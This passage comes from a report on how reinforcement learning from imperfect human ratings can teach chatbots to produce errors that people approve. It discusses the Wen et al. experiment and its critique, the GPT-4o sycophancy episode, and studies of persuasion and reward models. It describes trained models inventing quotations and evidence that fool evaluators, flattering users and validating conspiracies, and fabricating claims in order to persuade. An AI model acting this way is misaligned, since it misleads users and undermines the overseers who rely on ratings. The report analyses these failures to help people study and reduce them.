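At the strongest pressure, the chatbot gives the wrong reply 89% of the time, although raters preferred that reply only 55% of the time. If raters spot half of the errors, the same pressure nearly eliminates the wrong reply. The result also depends heavily on the starting model. If that model gave the wrong reply only 1% of the time, training at a β of 10 would raise this to about 8%.

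Some developers use the reward model in a simpler way, by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. The wrong reply is then kept whenever it appears among those answers, however small its lead in reward. With four answers from the evenly split chatbot, that happens 94% of the time.

Training can also change which kinds of error remain. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct, 10% contain an obvious error that raters spot 80% of the time, and 10% contain a subtle one that they spot 10% of the time. If *q* stays at 0.7 and the reward model can tell the two kinds of error apart, then at a β of only 1, obvious errors fall to about 2% of answers and subtle ones rise to 17%. The overall error rate barely changes, from 20% to 19%. Raters are as careful as before, but they now spot only 16% of the errors instead of 45%, because training has removed most of the obvious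 ones.

### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in 2024, using questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. A small model, Llama 2 7B, had to choose between two answers to each question and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it with RLHF separately on two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site.

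Afterwards, 35 evaluators judged arguments from before and after training without knowing which were which. They could read the passage, but had only three minutes per question. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The researchers had dropped applicants who did badly in a practice round.

A second experiment used programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers had too little human data to train a reward model, so they imitated one by rewarding a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They used two tests because students in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

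| Task and source of reward | False approvals before RLHF | False approvals after | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two rates are for the same questions. Overall, evaluators approved more of the trained models' answers, but those answers were barely more likely to be correct. In the first row, evaluators judged the trained model's answers less accurately than chance.

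Evaluators of the reading answers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change. The change also affected most evaluators rather than a few gullible ones. Depending on the experiment, between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes after the model was trained.

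After training, wrong answers were harder to catch in a quick check. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the untrained model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model made up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The untrained model also sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which was easy to notice.

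Faulty programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so students relied more on their own tests. One such program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of that set but often failed an evaluator's first test.

### A reward model that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran part of this work and found serious problems in the code. The reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

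The model in training saw only the first few hundred tokens of the story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% did not contain enough information to settle the question. The model therefore usually had to guess, and could improve only how persuasively it argued. In the critics' rerun, the model ended up choosing the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

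In the bleach calculation, a reward model without the story would have an *r* close to zero. Its scores would then depend almost entirely on style and plausibility, just as the outcome depends on *q* when raters miss the error.

Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems in the version based on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the reward model and the trained model the full story, which required switching to Llama 3.1 8B because the story is too long for Llama 2. They also had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

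It is less clear which repair stopped the reward hacking, in which reward rises while accuracy falls. When the critics took the full stories away again while keeping the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking didn't return. In their summary, the critics attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but this result means the new model or the new instructions must have mattered too.

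They also didn't repeat the human study with the repaired model. It makes far fewer errors, but nobody has measured how many of the remaining ones people would approve. As in the example with obvious and subtle errors, a model's errors can become harder to spot even if they don't become more common.

The programming experiment has milder problems. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics did not rerun this experiment and would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

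An earlier version of the critique, from December 2025, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that the reward model's flaws were part of the design, because real raters don't have time to check a long article either. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on them in full. They also say they never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception directly.

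The comparison with hurried raters has some merit, since real raters miss most errors in some settings. But a rater with three minutes and the passage can still look something up, which the reward model could not do because it didn't have the story. The paper doesn't mention this and presents its setup as a standard RLHF pipeline. The critics reply that developers would treat the missing text as a major bug.

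I think the human results still show that training a model to sound right, with little or no check on whether it is right, can make people more likely to approve its errors. They don't show that ordinary RLHF does this, and the increases of 18 to 24 points are poor estimates of what happens at a company that gives its reward model the relevant text. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that this experiment measures how strongly that incentive affects models in practice.

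### Signs from deployed chatbots

The best-documented case in a deployed product is OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

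Before the release, automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The case shows that ratings can improve while a model gets worse, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where approval rose but accuracy did not. It is weaker evidence about factual errors, because OpenAI doesn't report how many false statements the update caused. The update also combined several changes, so nobody can say how much the thumbs data contributed.

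A user who believes a false answer has no reason to press thumbs-down. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, describes people who came to believe in conspiracies after the chatbot validated their suspicions. Some acted on these beliefs, and most expressed continued belief instead of regret. The chatbot mostly agreed with what users already thought and seldom invented anything outright. The study also found that conversations with potential for this kind of harm received thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate.

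Paid raters, unlike users, usually judge answers to someone else's question. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this should reduce sycophancy, since a person who asks a question based on a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. They haven't tested this idea, and a paid rater can have the same misconception or favor the reply that seems kinder to the user.

Meta relied mainly on paid raters to train its chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, but still had little information about whether replies were true. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the social chat model. Trained raters ranked replies by how engaging they were, and their choices supplied the main reward. The two questions they answered throughout the project were whether a reply refused needlessly and whether it used a stock phrase. A rater who noticed a false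 claim could still easily have ranked the reply first.

By the seventh version, the model scored 79.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the Llama model that Meta used for comparison scored 83.6%. This drop shows that a model can lose accuracy on factual questions while it improves on what raters are asked to judge. It doesn't show that raters rewarded false claims, because further training of almost any kind can erode knowledge.

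The twelfth version shows what can happen when training optimizes too heavily for a learned reward. A reward model trained on user conversations scored it above the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but in a live test the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta's team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

They also filtered the training pairs, limiting how much two replies could differ in length or number of emojis. This makes it harder for the reward model to learn that longer replies win. In the bleach calculation, such a filter acts on *q*, the preference for the wrong reply among people who miss its error. A similar limit on differences in confidence might help with factual errors, but confidence is harder to measure, and sometimes the more confident answer should win.

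### What reward models prefer

Researchers can also test reward models directly, without training a chatbot. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed had a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

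Corrections therefore earned higher rewards than agreement on most questions, which suggests these reward models carry some information about truth. For the other questions, the researchers checked whether a higher reward for agreement leads to worse behavior. They generated several replies from a chatbot and kept the one with the highest reward. The more replies they generated, the more often the reply they kept agreed with the user's mistake. On questions where corrections earned more, the same procedure made agreement less common.

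This test doesn't show how much of the problem began with raters who missed errors. A reward model may score a false reply highly because raters liked such replies, or because it lacks the information to detect the mistake. The test also covers only errors that the user suggested, which raters have a motive to agree with and may also overlook.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) looks at misleading language more broadly. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true but misleading statements also became more common in a test called Marketplace. Such language is especially hard to catch when checking for errors, because a literally true statement contains nothing to mark as false.

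In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots. For some chatbots, a reward model chose each reply from at least 12 candidates. It was trained to predict changes of opinion, and truth played no part in the reward. This made open-weight models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive on average. Across the study, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

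*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) went further and trained Qwen3 models with a reward that depended only on how far they shifted a listener's belief. With stubborn listeners, the number of invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Neither study used ordinary ratings, which usually depend partly on accuracy. Both are closest to the case where *r* is zero, and they suggest that inventing claims can bring a high reward if nobody penalizes it.

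### Rewards that don't depend on a rater

Developers can avoid passing on raters' mistakes by rewarding a model only when a program confirms that its answer is right. This works well for mathematics and code. Nie and colleagues note that models built for practical tasks benefit from such rewards, whereas social chat has no comparable test. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the factors in its rewards, but doesn't say how much weight each has or who judges correctness, so it is hard to tell how far other methods have replaced human ratings of fact.

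For comparison, Wen and colleagues used checkable rewards. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test in the benchmark. Both became more accurate, and false approvals rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. But rewarding only the final answer didn't penalize false statements in the reading model's explanations. The explanations didn't improve, and evaluators often found them too unconvincing to reach a verdict.

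A weak automatic check can cause the same trouble as a weak rater. The model whose programs fooled the students was also trained with an automatic reward, but that reward used only two easy tests. Most of the answers discussed in this report, such as medical advice, have no complete set of tests to run.

Developers can use an LLM judge for these, and it may catch many more errors than people do, as GPT-5 did in Cecil and Freedman's study. But the judge can still prefer the less accurate answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise answers containing planted errors, with or without a user's comment on what was wrong. The revisions made with the comment fixed more of the errors, yet an LLM judge tended to prefer those made without it. The same judge had correctly preferred the original answers to the corrupted ones when little else differed. It could evidently detect the errors then,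 but it overlooked them or gave them too little weight when the answers differed in other ways.
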